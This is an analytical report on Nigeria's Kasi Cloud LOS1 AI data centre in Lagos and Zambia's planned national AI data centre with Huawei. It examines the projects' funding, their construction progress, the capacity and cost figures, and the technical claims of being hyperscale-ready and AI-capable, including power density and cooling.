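# Nigeria's Kasi Cloud AI data centre in Lagos and Zambia's national AI data centre plan with Huawei

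## The two events of May 2026 and the terms they use

A data centre is a building that supplies computers with power, cooling, network links and security. On 19 May 2026, the Nigerian company Kasi Cloud Datacenters held a ceremony for LOS1, the data centre it is developing in Lekki, a coastal district of Lagos, Nigeria. On 26 May, Zambia's e-government agency signed a memorandum of understanding with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms and computing equipment, that covers a national AI data centre. The Nigerian project has a building and investors, while the Zambian one so far has a signed statement of intent. Officials and developers in both countries defend the projects with much the same argument.

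### The ceremony in Lagos

Kasi Cloud (2026) called the event a "flag-off", the Nigerian English term for a ceremonial start, and presented LOS1 as part of West Africa's first "hyperscale-ready, AI-capable, carrier-neutral data centre platform". Babajide Sanwo-Olu, the governor of Lagos State, cut the ribbon. According to photo captions that Kasi Cloud published with a paid post on the news site Techpoint Africa, the people beside him were Taiwo Oyedele, the federal finance minister; Aminu Umar-Sadiq, head of the Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority (NSIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund; and Johnson Agogbua, Kasi's founder and chief executive. Agogbua led the governor on a tour with Dean Nelson, the founder of iMasons, an association of data centre professionals.

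The company described a site of about four hectares next to the landing stations of six undersea cables, with a planned capacity of about 100 megawatts once the whole campus is built. LOS1 is the first of four buildings, according to Tech Economy's *Kasi Cloud Set to Commission its AI-ready LOS1 Data Centre* (2026), a sponsored article published the day before the ceremony. Kasi offered the campus to Nigerian companies, banks and government agencies as a place to run the computing they now buy abroad.

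The announcement also used the word "commissioning", which has two meanings. Nigerian officials commission a road or a hospital when they inaugurate it. To an engineer, commissioning means testing and switching on a building's systems before customers use them. Kasi's event was plainly an inauguration. In the last paragraph of its release, the company wrote that phased commissioning, systems integration and "customer readiness activities" would follow the ceremony, before full commercial operations. Some of the trade press missed this. Developing Telecoms' *Kasi Cloud Datacenters completes hyperscale AI data centre in Lagos* reports a completion in its title but describes LOS1 in the text as the first phase of a campus.

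Kasi's release is also a weak record of what the guests said. The company and NSIA published different versions. In the paid post, Umar-Sadiq congratulates Kasi in the same words that Kasi Cloud (2022) attributed to his predecessor, Uche Orji, at the groundbreaking four years earlier. NSIA's version quotes a different, longer statement from Umar-Sadiq. Both versions quote Governor Sanwo-Olu on Lagos's need for infrastructure, but he said those sentences at a conference in 2021. The photographs are better evidence, and show the governor, the minister and the head of the fund at the site.

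### Kasi Cloud's founders and investors

Agogbua spent about three decades building networks before he founded Kasi. According to AI Magazine (2026), he went from UUNET, one of the first commercial internet providers in the United States, to the optical networking firm Movaz, then to the team that helped design what became the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, and then to Meta, where he worked on connecting new users. His co-founder, Mark Adams, was chief strategy officer at Equinix, a large American data centre company. They formally presented the idea at the Pacific Telecommunications Council conference in early 2020. Agogbua then flew to Nigeria and spent the pandemic visiting sites and asking companies what they needed. Kasi bought 4.2 hectares when, by the magazine's account, most Nigerian operators worked from single plots or converted containers. The first money came from the founders,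 family offices and Meadow Lane, an investment firm formerly called DH Capital.

Kasi broke ground in Lekki on 19 April 2022. Sanwo-Olu was the guest of honour then too, and Orji attended for NSIA, which Kasi already counted as a key investor. Kasi described a $250 million campus that would attract hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. In its 2022 release, Kasi did not mention AI or make any claim about sovereignty, the two themes that dominated the 2026 announcement.

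Sources disagree on when the foundations were laid. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that NSIA joined in 2022, that its money paid for site preparation, and that the foundations were laid in 2023. Technology Magazine (2026), in another version of the same profile, dates the foundations to 2022. The later date seems more likely because it leaves time to prepare the site after the April 2022 ceremony, but both versions appear to rely on what the company told the magazines.

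NSIA is a public body that invests surplus oil revenue on behalf of the Nigerian federation. It holds shares in Kasi and has also lent to the project, but its accounts give reason to question whether progress has been steady. NSIA's *Special Purpose US Dollar Consolidated and Separate Financial Statements* for 2025 value its Kasi shares at $529,000, down 91.5 per cent from $6.24 million a year earlier. The fund published these accounts, which include a directors' report signed in March 2026, within two months of the ceremony.

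*NSIA Under Scrutiny* (Augie, 2026) treats the markdown as a sign that the project has stalled. It notes that Kasi's website had posted no news since 2022, and that NSIA classes the shares as "Level III", meaning that they have no market price. Both points are weak evidence. Shares in an unlisted company normally fall into that class, and NSIA had put the Kasi stake there a year earlier, when it still valued the stake at more than $6 million. Although the website had no recent news, Agogbua was describing the building to a Nigerian newspaper in December 2025.

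NSIA says revenue and operating earnings are the key inputs when it values holdings of this kind, so the markdown may mean only that Kasi was not yet earning money. Even so, the fund's valuation of Kasi at the end of 2025 did not reflect the confidence its managing director expressed in May 2026. Augie also reports that NSIA has $15.46 million of debt exposure to the project through a property subsidiary, at an interest rate 7.5 percentage points above a dollar benchmark. On those figures, the fund has much more exposure to the project as a lender than as a shareholder.

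### The signing in Lusaka

The Zambian memorandum of understanding is between the Smart Zambia Institute (the government's e-government agency) and Huawei Technologies Zambia, according to Zambia Monitor's *Zambia targets digital hub status as govt signs AI partnership with Huawei* (2026). They signed it at the Zambia Mobile Congress in Lusaka. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026) says the signing was on a Tuesday, and Lusaka Times' *Govt. launches 2026 Zambia Mobile Congress* (2026) is dated Tuesday 26 May. Vice-President Mutale Nalumango opened the congress. Other speakers included Percy Chinyama, who heads the institute; Kasali Musenge, the government's chief technology officer; Chen Li, a regional vice-president of Huawei; and Han Jing, the Chinese ambassador. The memorandum includes the data centre, AI services for ministries, and training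 for 5,000 technology workers. Memorandums of understanding usually create no binding duty to build or pay.

### The political setting

Both events came soon after a summit in Nairobi on 12 May, where African leaders and France discussed AI alongside energy, agriculture and finance. According to TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset*, published in June 2026, 30 heads of state signed a declaration calling for investment in data centres and cloud computing and for African-led ownership of data and AI systems. A few years earlier, African AI policy had dealt mainly with ethics, digital literacy and support for start-ups. TechCabal attributes the change to a growing view that computing power is a strategic asset. It also cites an industry estimate that Africa has nearly 20 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data centre capacity.

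Money and electricity limit what governments can do about that. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power. The project is on hold after talks stalled over its financing and electricity needs. Kenyan officials acknowledged that it would need more electricity than the country could currently dedicate to one data centre. TechCabal concludes that governments are looking for foreign capital while trying to keep control of data and computing at home, and leaves open whether they can do both.

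The choice of foreign partner is also political. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, Okolo (2026) describes the United States and China as rivals for influence over African AI, with different approaches to building capacity there. Zambia has turned to Huawei, a Chinese supplier that has had an office in the country since 2004. Kasi is a Nigerian company with a second office in Virginia, and its founders spent most of their careers at American technology firms.

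### What the terms mean

In colocation, a data centre operator rents out space, power and cooling, and customers bring their own computers. A carrier-neutral data centre is open to any telecoms operator that wants to connect customers there. NSIA (2026) lists colocation first among Kasi's services, but also includes cloud computing, storage and AI processing. For these other services, someone has to buy the computers as well as the building, so the costs are very different from those of colocation.

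A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that runs cloud services on a very large scale, renting computing and storage to customers over a network. A cloud region is the set of data centres in one area from which a provider sells these services. In September 2026, for instance, a smaller company announced a Lagos region in addition to its regions in Johannesburg and Lisbon, so that its customers could choose to run their servers in Nigeria, according to APO Group's *AFRICLOUD LLC* page. A city can have many data centres without having a hyperscaler's cloud region. Kasi's term "hyperscale-ready" means that a hyperscaler could move into the building, not that one has.

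Data centre companies measure size by electrical power more often than by floor area. Critical IT load is the power available to the computers, in megawatts (MW), excluding cooling and losses. The computers sit in standardised metal cabinets called racks, and rack density is the power one rack draws, in kilowatts (kW). In ThisDay's *Agogbua* (2025), the chief executive said Kasi's racks draw between 8 and 100 kW, and that the density a customer selects determines how many racks a hall can hold. One megawatt can power 125 racks at 8 kW each, or ten at 100 kW.

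The densest racks usually hold graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips most used for AI. GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once, and AI models consist largely of such calculations. Engineers train a model by running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. Training the most capable models takes thousands of GPUs and lasts weeks or months. Running a model means using it after training to answer a question or score a transaction, and a small model can run on a single GPU or even an ordinary processor.

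Being close to users matters less for training a model than for running one. Nobody waits for each step of training, so a company can train its model wherever power and chips are cheap. Running a model near its users saves a little time on every request and can keep sensitive records in the country. NSIA describes Kasi as Nigeria's first "AI factory" and mentions both uses, from training language models to detecting fraud. A bank needs only a tiny fraction of the hardware to detect fraud that a developer needs to build a leading language model.

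### The builders' argument

Neither Kasi nor NSIA sets out its case as a formal argument, but their statements rest on three premises:

1. A data centre in the country can have reliable power.
2. Local customers will use it instead of cloud services abroad.
3. Hosting data and computing at home gives the country control over them.

The builders conclude from these that a country should support such a data centre with its own money and political backing, because it will then keep at home the spending that now goes abroad and own part of the foundation of its AI economy. Kasi calls this a transition "from digital consumer to digital owner".

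The company designed the data centre to connect directly to the national high-voltage grid, supplemented by gas, solar panels and batteries. Technology Magazine covers this under the heading "Solving Africa's power problem". Agogbua appears to have gone further, judging by the headline of Tech Economy's report on an industry conference in Lagos, *Power 'No Longer a Problem' for African Data Centers*. But the consensus in that report was narrower. Executives said the biggest obstacles were now reliability and distribution, rather than generating electricity. The company's case still depends on showing that the supply is reliable, because the computers run day and night.

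The case for demand starts with Kasi's estimate that Nigerian enterprises spend $850 million a year on foreign cloud infrastructure. NSIA writes that banks, government institutions and online retailers use up scarce foreign currency this way, and that a local alternative would save it. The fund also expects demand from Google, Amazon and Meta, and Agogbua held design sessions with hyperscalers while planning the building. Kasi therefore hopes both to attract hyperscalers as tenants and to win customers from them. These aims are compatible, since a hyperscaler could rent halls in Lekki and sell cloud services from them. But Nigerian customers would then still be paying a foreign company, and part of the promised saving would disappear.

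The political case for both projects rests on the third premise. Kasi objects that the money Nigerian enterprises spend on foreign cloud infrastructure leaves the economy and "sits under foreign legal jurisdiction". NSIA calls the project "sovereignty infrastructure" because, it argues, data processed in Nigeria under Nigerian law builds Nigerian capability. Zambian officials make a similar argument. Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership* reports that Nalumango said the planned centre would allow the country to store critical data within its borders. At the same congress, Musenge applied a stricter standard, calling dependence on outside technical expertise a sovereignty risk in itself. That standard applies to a centre built with Huawei as much as to a server in Europe.

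The project could survive the failure of some premises better than others. It would have no service to sell without reliable power. If it had no customers, it would save no foreign currency even if the building worked perfectly. If only the third premise failed, Kasi might still be a sound business, but NSIA would have to justify its investment like any other, by the return on it and the imports it replaced. Demand is less uncertain in Zambia, because the government intends to use AI services in all 25 of its ministries and could be the centre's main customer. The case there depends more on power and control.

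## How much of the Lagos campus has been built

Kasi has put up one of the three or four buildings it plans in Lekki. In mid-2026 it was still preparing the first part of that building, a 5.5 MW data hall, for customers. The 100 MW in the headlines is for the complete campus, which would probably cost several times the $250 million usually reported for the project.

### From construction to commercial operation

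A data centre goes through four stages and earns a regular income only in the last. During construction, contractors put up the building and install its transformers, batteries, chillers and cables. During commissioning, engineers start each machine alone, then run all the systems together, usually with electric heaters standing in for the computers. They also cut the outside power supply to check that the batteries and generators take over. The operator then gets the building ready for customers by bringing in telecoms companies, obtaining certificates and fitting out space for each tenant. Commercial operation begins when customers' computers run there under a paid contract.

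Kasi intends to overlap the stages, so tenants could occupy one floor while builders work on the next. The company will complete and test the core systems first and adapt the rest as tenants arrive, according to MEXC's *Inside Kasi Cloud, Nigeria's first 100MW AI data centre in Lagos* (2026), a repost of a journalist's account of a site tour. A customer that takes a whole floor may need months of changes to power, cooling and security, so a building can be called open long before most of it is in use.

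LOS1 was still under construction during that tour on 25 January 2026. Workers were installing steel columns to carry the busbars, the solid metal conductors that distribute power through the building. Some cabling was exposed, and the floors did not yet have their epoxy coating. Kasi expected to finish 5.5 MW of capacity in April and to begin commercial operations by the end of June. MEXC also reports that construction began in the second quarter of 2023, which supports the later of the two reported dates for the foundations.

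In NSIA's 19 May announcement, *Kasi Cloud Datacenters Commissions West Africa's First HyperscaleReady, AI-Capable Data Centre Campus* (2026), Umar-Sadiq calls LOS1 "AI-ready and open for business". Agogbua makes a weaker claim in the same document, describing a "transition from development into commissioning and operational readiness". His wording fits the release's schedule, which included further work after the ceremony. If engineers still had systems to commission, the building was not yet open to customers in the ordinary sense.

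Several reports went further than Agogbua. *Kasi Cloud & Data Centers Opens Initial Phase of 100MW Facility in Nigeria* (Oladimeji, 2026) described LOS1 as the first building on the site to become operational. ITEdgeNews' *LOS1 Launch Signals New Era for Nigeria's Digital Sovereignty and Cloud Infrastructure* called it the "first operational deployment". Neither article names a customer or describes a service in use, and both appear to be based on the company's announcement.

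Coverage from the following weeks supports the more cautious reading. Data Centre Magazine's *Kasi Cloud* (2026), a profile in the June issue, said the facility was preparing to take on its first customers. Magazines go to press before they appear, so this may describe May. In July, TechCabal's *Nigeria's data centres face major test under CBN's local hosting mandate* (2026) still described Kasi as developing its campus. Agogbua told TechCabal by email that Nigeria had enough data centre space for banks to move their data back to the country. The article names no bank that had already moved into LOS1, though Agogbua would have had good reason to mention one.

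Nobody appears to have announced a customer, a certificate or a start of service at LOS1 in the second half of 2026. A customer may have moved in without publicity, since press coverage after July is sparse and tenants such as banks often keep the location of their computers private. On the public evidence, though, Kasi missed its target of starting commercial operations by the end of June, and LOS1 was last known to be somewhere between commissioning and readiness for customers.

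Certification is a useful marker of progress because an outside body grants it. Agogbua told ThisDay in December 2025 that the Central Bank of Nigeria requires data centres used by banks to have Tier III certification. Tier III means that staff can service any one piece of power or cooling equipment without switching off the computers. The Uptime Institute, the American organisation behind the tier system, certifies the design and the finished building separately, and the building certificate requires on-site tests. In its release, Kasi says only that the campus is "aligned with" Tier III under TIA-942, a different industry standard, while ITEdgeNews reports that Kasi built it to the Uptime Institute's standard. Neither claim requires an inspection. In the December interview, Agogbua said Kasi was still working on the ISO certificates it needed, which cover areas such as information security.

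### How the capacity figures fit together

Accounts of the project give four capacity figures, which describe different things. The smallest, 5.5 MW, is for the data hall on one floor of LOS1, which Kasi plans to upgrade later to 8 MW. Four of the building's six floors are for data halls, and at 8 MW each they give the building its full capacity of 32 MW. Agogbua told ThisDay that the 32 MW is critical IT load.

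The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that the first phase includes the 5.5 MW hall and 7.5 MW "allocated to the ground floor ecosystem layer". This floor seems to be for smaller customers and network companies, since Kasi is offering the upper floors to large cloud companies. The two figures may add up to a first phase of 13 MW, or the 5.5 MW hall may be on the ground floor and form part of its 7.5 MW. Even 13 MW would be about two-fifths of the building's planned capacity and 13 per cent of the campus's.

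Some sources give three buildings and others four because Kasi has a permit for four but plans only 100 MW for the whole campus. Ngozika Agogbua, the company's global director of marketing and sales operations, said during the January tour that the available power would support only about three. At 32 MW each, three buildings would need 96 MW and four would need 128 MW. Agogbua said Kasi could also divide the power among four buildings, with less for each. The sponsored Tech Economy article that counts four buildings wrongly gives the campus's 100 MW as the power for LOS1 alone, which is a 32 MW building.

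Kasi's release gives 100 MW as critical IT capacity, but Agogbua told ThisDay that the campus substation can deliver 100 MW in total, some of which has to run the cooling. A 100 MW supply would leave about 69 MW for computers at a PUE of 1.45, the efficiency he said Kasi was building for. The campus could therefore reach 100 MW of critical IT load only with a larger grid connection or on-site generators adding to the supply.

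The company's release gives the site's area as about four hectares, and Agogbua, Data Centre Magazine and Tech Economy all give 4.2. MEXC's figure of 42 hectares is almost certainly an error, perhaps a misplaced decimal point or a misreading of 42,000 square metres, which equals 4.2 hectares. Kasi gave capacity figures for LOS1 of 32 MW in December and 5.5 MW in January, although Oladimeji writes that it has not disclosed the building's capacity. The May release gives no figure for the building, and Kasi has not published how much of that capacity has passed its tests.

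Reports also differ on how many racks each floor can hold. Agogbua told ThisDay 1,100 to 1,400. Five months later, Tech Economy reported 400 to 760 in a floor's main halls and another 160 in its high-density AI halls. The later figures fit the power supply better, because 1,100 racks at 8 kW each would draw 8.8 MW, more than the floor's planned maximum of 8 MW. If every rack in the AI halls drew 100 kW, 8 MW would run only 80 of the 160, so a floor with the densest equipment would run out of power before space.

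Kasi's first hall, at 5.5 MW, would add about a tenth to the live capacity of Nigeria's commercial data centres, which TechCabal puts at 50 to 56 MW. Agogbua, citing the government's technology agency, told BusinessDay that the national figure was less than 30 MW, in which case the hall would add more than 18%. TechCabal's figure for installed capacity is much higher, at about 124 MW, because it includes projects that companies have built but not fully equipped. Kasi's competitors also advertise more capacity than they run. For example, Open Access Data Centres is expanding its newest Lagos campus to 24 MW, but the hall in operation there provides 1.5 MW.

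### What $250 million would pay for

MEXC cites a guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that puts the cost of a data centre at $9 million to $15 million per megawatt. This covers land, construction, power and cooling, but not the computers, which customers buy themselves in colocation. At those prices, $250 million would pay for about 17 to 28 MW, less than the 32 MW planned for LOS1, which would cost $288 million to $480 million. The full 100 MW would cost $900 million to $1.5 billion, so even if Kasi had already raised the whole $250 million, it would need another $650 million to $1.25 billion.

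The $250 million may have been meant to cover 20 MW rather than 100 MW. Augie describes the project that NSIA first backed as a 20 MW data centre. At that size, $250 million comes to $12.5 million per megawatt, near the middle of the industry range. Kasi appears to have expanded its plans while the press kept repeating the old price.

Kasi also has not shown that it has raised or spent that much. In December 2025 Agogbua told ThisDay that the company had put "tens of millions of dollars" into the facility. That is plausible for a building with one hall nearly finished, since a 5.5 MW data centre would cost $50 million to $83 million at the industry rate. The comparison is rough because Kasi has had to pay early for things that later halls will share, including the building's shell, the substation and deep fibre ducts, so the first megawatts should cost more than the campus average. Agogbua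 also said that Kasi builds more cheaply than others, but he gave no figure to check this against.

The known contribution from the sovereign wealth fund, NSIA, is a modest part of the total. Its accounts show $6.4 million of new investment in 2024 in the small group of holdings that includes Kasi. Most of that must have gone to Kasi, judging by the fund's valuation of its stake that December. With the debt that Augie reports, this comes to about $22 million. The rest came from American partners and other early investors. Agogbua told BusinessDay that the American partners had "invested massively", but the company did not disclose the total.

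Agogbua told ThisDay that Kasi was about to enter another phase of funding and would approach institutions with a mandate to develop Africa, along with long-term infrastructure investors. In May he described a continuing cycle of raising capital, building, and raising capital again. According to the May release, NSIA and its co-investors reaffirmed their commitment to expanding capacity at Lekki. None of these statements includes an amount, a lender or a date. Kasi may also have to divide the money between Lekki and other sites, since it has bought land in Abuja and in Nigeria's South-South region, where Oladimeji reports that it is developing a data centre at Eket.

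An investor could reasonably prefer to build in stages. Fitting out 100 MW before customers had signed would leave expensive equipment idle, and Kasi can use the rent from one floor to persuade lenders to finance the next. But nobody has yet publicly committed to paying for most of the announced capacity.

### How many GPUs the first hall could run

The number of GPUs a hall can run depends on the power use of the whole server, which also includes processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia rates its DGX B200 server, which holds eight Blackwell GPUs, at a maximum of about 14.3 kW, or about 1.8 kW per GPU. The DGX B200 is a suitable example because it is air-cooled, and BusinessDay reports that LOS1 will at first support GPUs only on a limited scale, with air cooling.

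A working cluster also needs separate storage and network switches that connect the servers. If these took 15 per cent of the hall's 5.5 MW, the remaining 4.675 MW could run 326 servers at 14.3 kW each, or about 2,600 GPUs. If they took 10 per cent, the hall could run nearly 2,800 GPUs, and at 20 per cent about 2,450. At 15 per cent, it could run about 3,700 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, whose eight-GPU server draws up to 10.2 kW, but each chip does less work. Chips newer than the B200 generally need more power each, so the hall would run fewer of them.

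The same method gives rough upper limits for the building and the campus. The costs in the table cover only the data centre, not the GPUs.

| Part of the project | Critical IT load | Cost at $9 million to $15 million per MW | Most B200 GPUs it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data hall | 5.5 MW | $50 million to $83 million | about 2,600 |
| LOS1, all four data floors | 32 MW | $288 million to $480 million | about 15,200 |
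| Whole campus | 100 MW | $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion | about 47,500 |

The first hall will almost certainly hold far fewer than 2,600 GPUs. That figure assumes all the power goes to AI, but Kasi is also offering the space for ordinary business computing. ITEdgeNews reports that customers can rent anything from a single server to whole aisles of racks. A bank's payment system or a company's stored files need few GPUs or none. Kasi does not appear to have announced the purchase or installation of any GPUs at LOS1.

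The first hall is very small by international standards. MEXC says large AI campuses typically aim for 50 to 100 MW or more, which would put Kasi's finished campus at the top of that range. The largest sites are far bigger. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, projected in late 2025 that several American sites would each pass 1,000 MW during 2026. Even after subtracting the power used for cooling, one such site would have more than a hundred times the capacity of Kasi's first hall and several times that of the whole planned campus.

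### Africa's share of AI compute

Kasi's executives present the campus as a response to Africa's tiny share of the world's computing capacity for AI. At the May launch, Ngozika Agogbua said the continent controls less than 1 per cent of it, according to ITEdgeNews. The account of the January tour gives a similar figure, less than 1 per cent of "announced GPU capacity", immediately before quoting Johnson Agogbua on Africa's absence from the AI race. The company is therefore probably the source of both figures, and neither article cites a dataset or study.

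Similar percentages circulate for other measures. *Legal aspects of data centres in Africa* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, states that Africa holds less than 1 per cent of global "data capacity". Johnson Agogbua told ThisDay that Africa has less than 2 per cent of the world's data centre footprint. These figures cover data centres of every kind, most of which contain few GPUs. The origin of the AI compute figure is uncertain, but it may have begun as a figure for data centres and changed as people repeated it.

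The claim is still plausible, because Africa has a small share of the world's data centres and companies have concentrated their spending on GPUs in other regions. But how much Kasi has changed depends on what is counted. Announced capacity could include all 100 MW of the Lekki campus now, years before most of it is built. Data centre capacity would include the first hall once it was running, while AI compute would include only the GPUs that customers had installed there. Even if customers filled the hall with GPUs, it would have less than 1 per cent of the capacity of one of the largest American sites.

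## What "hyperscale-ready" and "AI-capable" mean

Both terms describe what a customer could install in LOS1, whether or not anyone has done so. The published details make "hyperscale-ready" a plausible description of the design, but no large cloud company appears to have announced a lease there. LOS1 is AI-capable in the modest sense that it should run air-cooled GPU servers from the start. The densest AI hardware will need liquid cooling, which Kasi does not seem to have put into service yet.

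The fullest technical account of the building is Frank Eleanya's report on the January site tour, dated 5 February 2026 on TechCabal's *Data centers* page and reposted by MEXC. Most of its technical detail comes from Agogbua's explanations during the tour, so it is a better guide to what Kasi designed than to what engineers have tested.

### Competing definitions of hyperscale

People in the industry use "hyperscale" to describe a type of operator, a size, or a style of design. AI Magazine (2026) uses the operator sense, in which a data centre is hyperscale if a large cloud company runs or fills it. Kasi is a landlord, so LOS1 would not qualify in this sense until such a company moved in.

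Definitions based on size have no agreed threshold. An old rule of thumb, usually attributed to the market research firm IDC, is 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet (about 930 square metres). MEXC's range for AI campuses is much higher, starting at 50 MW. The same article says 30 to 50 MW used to be standard for large enterprise data centres.

Kasi's first hall could pass the older test but fail the newer 50 MW one. Its 5.5 MW could power 5,000 ordinary servers at 1.1 kW each, more than many of them draw, but is only about a ninth of 50 MW. If customers filled the hall with AI servers, it would fail the older test too, because it would hold only about 330 of them, although it would do far more computing. The complete LOS1 building would also fall short of 50 MW, at 32 MW, so only the full campus would pass the newer test.

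Data Centre Magazine (2026) emphasises the design sense, saying that Kasi is set apart by "not simply scale, but the design philosophy". Large cloud companies repeat the same hall, rack and power layout, which lets them buy parts in bulk and move work from a failed machine to an identical one. Kasi's plan partly fits this approach, since LOS1's data floors share the same planned capacity and the other buildings would follow the same pattern. But Kasi also plans to adapt whole floors to individual tenants and to rent out single servers on the ground floor, as a colocation company would.

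The May release describes the campus as designed to "hyperscale standards". Kasi does not name any, and the industry has no single hyperscale standard.

### What "hyperscale-ready" claims

When "hyperscale-ready" describes a data centre's design, it has to mean that a hyperscaler could move in without replacing the structure, power distribution or cooling.

Some of LOS1's features fit that claim. At Meta, Agogbua worked with racks of up to 58 units, which stand 2.73 metres tall, according to AI Magazine. A common rack has 42 units and is about two metres tall. Taller racks weigh more and need higher ceilings and doorways. On the tour, Eleanya saw unusually high ceilings, wide corridors and thick, closely spaced columns. Agogbua also recalled arguing with architects who had underestimated the size of the transformers, which affected the doors, wall openings and order of installation.

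Agogbua argued that Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft have difficulty entering new markets and building at scale, and that Kasi has the power and space they need, according to The Issues Magazine's *Firm unveils first phase of 100MW data centre*. None of the three appears to have announced a lease at LOS1. In Singapore, by contrast, customers had committed to more than 90 per cent of a 58 MW "AI-ready" data centre before it opened, according to Singtel's *Nxera opens Singapore's highest power-density, most energy efficient and multi-tenanted data centre*.

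A signed lease would be better evidence that the building is hyperscale-ready than any description of it, because a hyperscaler's engineers check a site against their own requirements before the company signs. The lack of a publicly known lease is weaker evidence that the building isn't ready, because a hyperscaler might turn down a well-designed building if it expected too few customers in Nigeria, or might rent space and keep the location private.

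### Why AI racks use so much power

A data centre is AI-capable if it can power, cool and physically support racks full of GPU servers. The term means little without figures for the power per rack and the number of racks that can run at that power, because almost any data centre can run a small model on one machine.

AI racks are dense largely because GPUs have to exchange data quickly. Engineers training a large model divide the work among many GPUs, which must combine their results after each step before starting the next, so one slow connection delays them all. In Nvidia's DGX B200 server, each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the same server, but only about 50 gigabytes per second over the network to another server. The fastest copper connections work over only a metre or two, so manufacturers pack the chips close together. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72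 GPUs in one rack that draws about 120 kW.

Many data centres in Lagos are built for racks that draw 5 to 10 kW, MEXC reports, while Kasi designed LOS1 for 10 to 100 kW. A single DGX B200 draws up to 14.3 kW, which would exceed the limit of those 5 to 10 kW racks. But GPU racks often draw between 50 and 150 kW, according to the same article, and an NVL72 cabinet would exceed Kasi's stated maximum.

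In *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud*, tech.africa argues that buying GPUs is the easier half of such a project, and that African deployments stall over powering and cooling them. The companies behind the South African project named power density, high-density cooling and hardware delivery times as their bottlenecks. If that is right, a building that provides the necessary power density and cooling is useful even before anyone has bought chips for it.

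Dense racks need large electric currents. On a 415-volt three-phase supply, a 10 kW rack draws about 14 amps and a 100 kW rack about 140. Separate cables for a row of 100 kW racks would form thick bundles that are hard to route and change. LOS1 instead uses busbars, which technicians can tap for power at any point along their length. According to the article, they can carry thousands of amps. For example, a 2,000-amp busbar at 415 volts could supply about 1.4 MW, enough for 14 racks at 100 kW each.

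The building also has to support the weight of the equipment. An NVL72 cabinet weighs about 1.36 tonnes, or roughly 1,900 kg per square metre on a footprint of 0.6 by 1.2 metres. Equinix's *LD9 London Data Center* (2023) gives floor limits of 1,250 to 1,500 kg per square metre for a conventional site. The comparison is approximate, because engineers can spread a cabinet's weight over the empty aisle around it. Kasi reinforced LOS1's high-density halls for heavier equipment and set the slab thickness to allow for the extra weight, but it does not appear to have published a floor limit.

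Customers normally install the network between GPUs themselves, and the building provides short cable routes and space for cable trays. Tech Economy mentions "Kasi Fabric integration" at LOS1. This is more likely to be a service that connects customers to telecoms companies and to each other than a network between GPUs, which engineers also call a fabric, because the article lists it with the building's fibre routes.

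### Air cooling and liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cold air through the front of each rack and blow it out hot at the back. Air-handling units then pass the hot air over coils carrying chilled water and return it to the hall.

The volume of air needed limits air cooling. If air warms by 12°C as it passes through a rack, a 10 kW rack needs about 0.7 cubic metres per second and a 100 kW rack about seven. The air would move through a cabinet front of 1.2 square metres at 0.6 metres per second for the smaller rack and nearly six for the larger. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of air speed, so ten times the flow through the same openings takes about a thousand times the power. About two litres of water per second would remove the same 100 kW with the same temperature rise, because water absorbs about 3,500 times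 as much heat as an equal volume of air.

There is no exact density at which air cooling stops working. The DGX B200, a GPU server, is air-cooled, and an operator can put one or two in a rack and leave the rest of the rack empty. This takes more floor space and longer cables between GPUs, which matters most for training large models. A profile of the developer GreenSquareDC published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that older data centres cannot accommodate GPU servers and that traditional air cooling cannot remove their heat.

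In direct-to-chip cooling, coolant flows through narrow channels in a metal plate on each processor and carries the heat out of the rack. A heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's own water without mixing the two liquids, and chillers or outdoor coolers then release the heat. Equinix offers direct-to-chip cooling for ordinary processors as well as GPUs at its OS3 site in Osaka. Other parts of a server, such as its power supplies, often still heat the air, so a liquid-cooled hall usually needs some air cooling too.

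This can work in a hot, humid city because processors run much hotter than tropical air, so warm water is enough to cool them. Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC, 2022) describes a water-cooled machine of this kind at the National University of Singapore. Outdoor radiators release the heat from the water. The room has no air conditioning, and natural air removes the heat that escapes into it. The storage and network equipment sits in a separate area kept at 26°C.

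Better cooling also reduces the electricity bill. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, puts the PUE of efficient air-cooled sites at 1.3 to 1.5, against about 1.1 to 1.2 for sites with better cooling. In its May release, Kasi set a target of 1.6 or lower, which is looser than the 1.45 Agogbua gave in December. To run 5.5 MW of computers, the first hall would draw 8.8 MW at a PUE of 1.6, compared with 6.3 MW at 1.15.

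Kasi has designed LOS1 for both methods. MEXC describes air-handling units more than four metres high, each able to remove hundreds of kilowatts of heat. Their three stages of fine filters remove dust and salt, which corrodes electronics near the sea. Some parts of the cooling system use magnetic drives, which Agogbua said make it quieter and let it speed up quickly when AI work suddenly produces more heat. In the high-density halls, he said, "You bring liquid directly to the rack, down to the chipset." Builders put drainage channels in the floor because Agogbua expects a pipe to burst eventually.

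The first customers will probably not get liquid cooling, since BusinessDay's *Kasi Cloud launches AI-ready Lagos facility as Africa fights for digital sovereignty* reports a limited, air-cooled start. Before the launch, Osasome had listed liquid-to-chip cooling among the building's main features in ITEdgeNews. Tech Economy's phrase "liquid-ready" may explain the difference. Kasi seems to have left space and connections so that liquid cooling can be installed when a tenant needs it.

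If so, the 100 kW figure does not describe the first racks. Two air-cooled DGX B200 servers in a rack would draw up to 28.6 kW, and four up to 57 kW, which already requires careful airflow management. Customers could still use such racks to run models, adapt existing ones or train small ones. Companies wanting NVL72 cabinets would have to wait for Kasi to install liquid cooling and raise its power limit.

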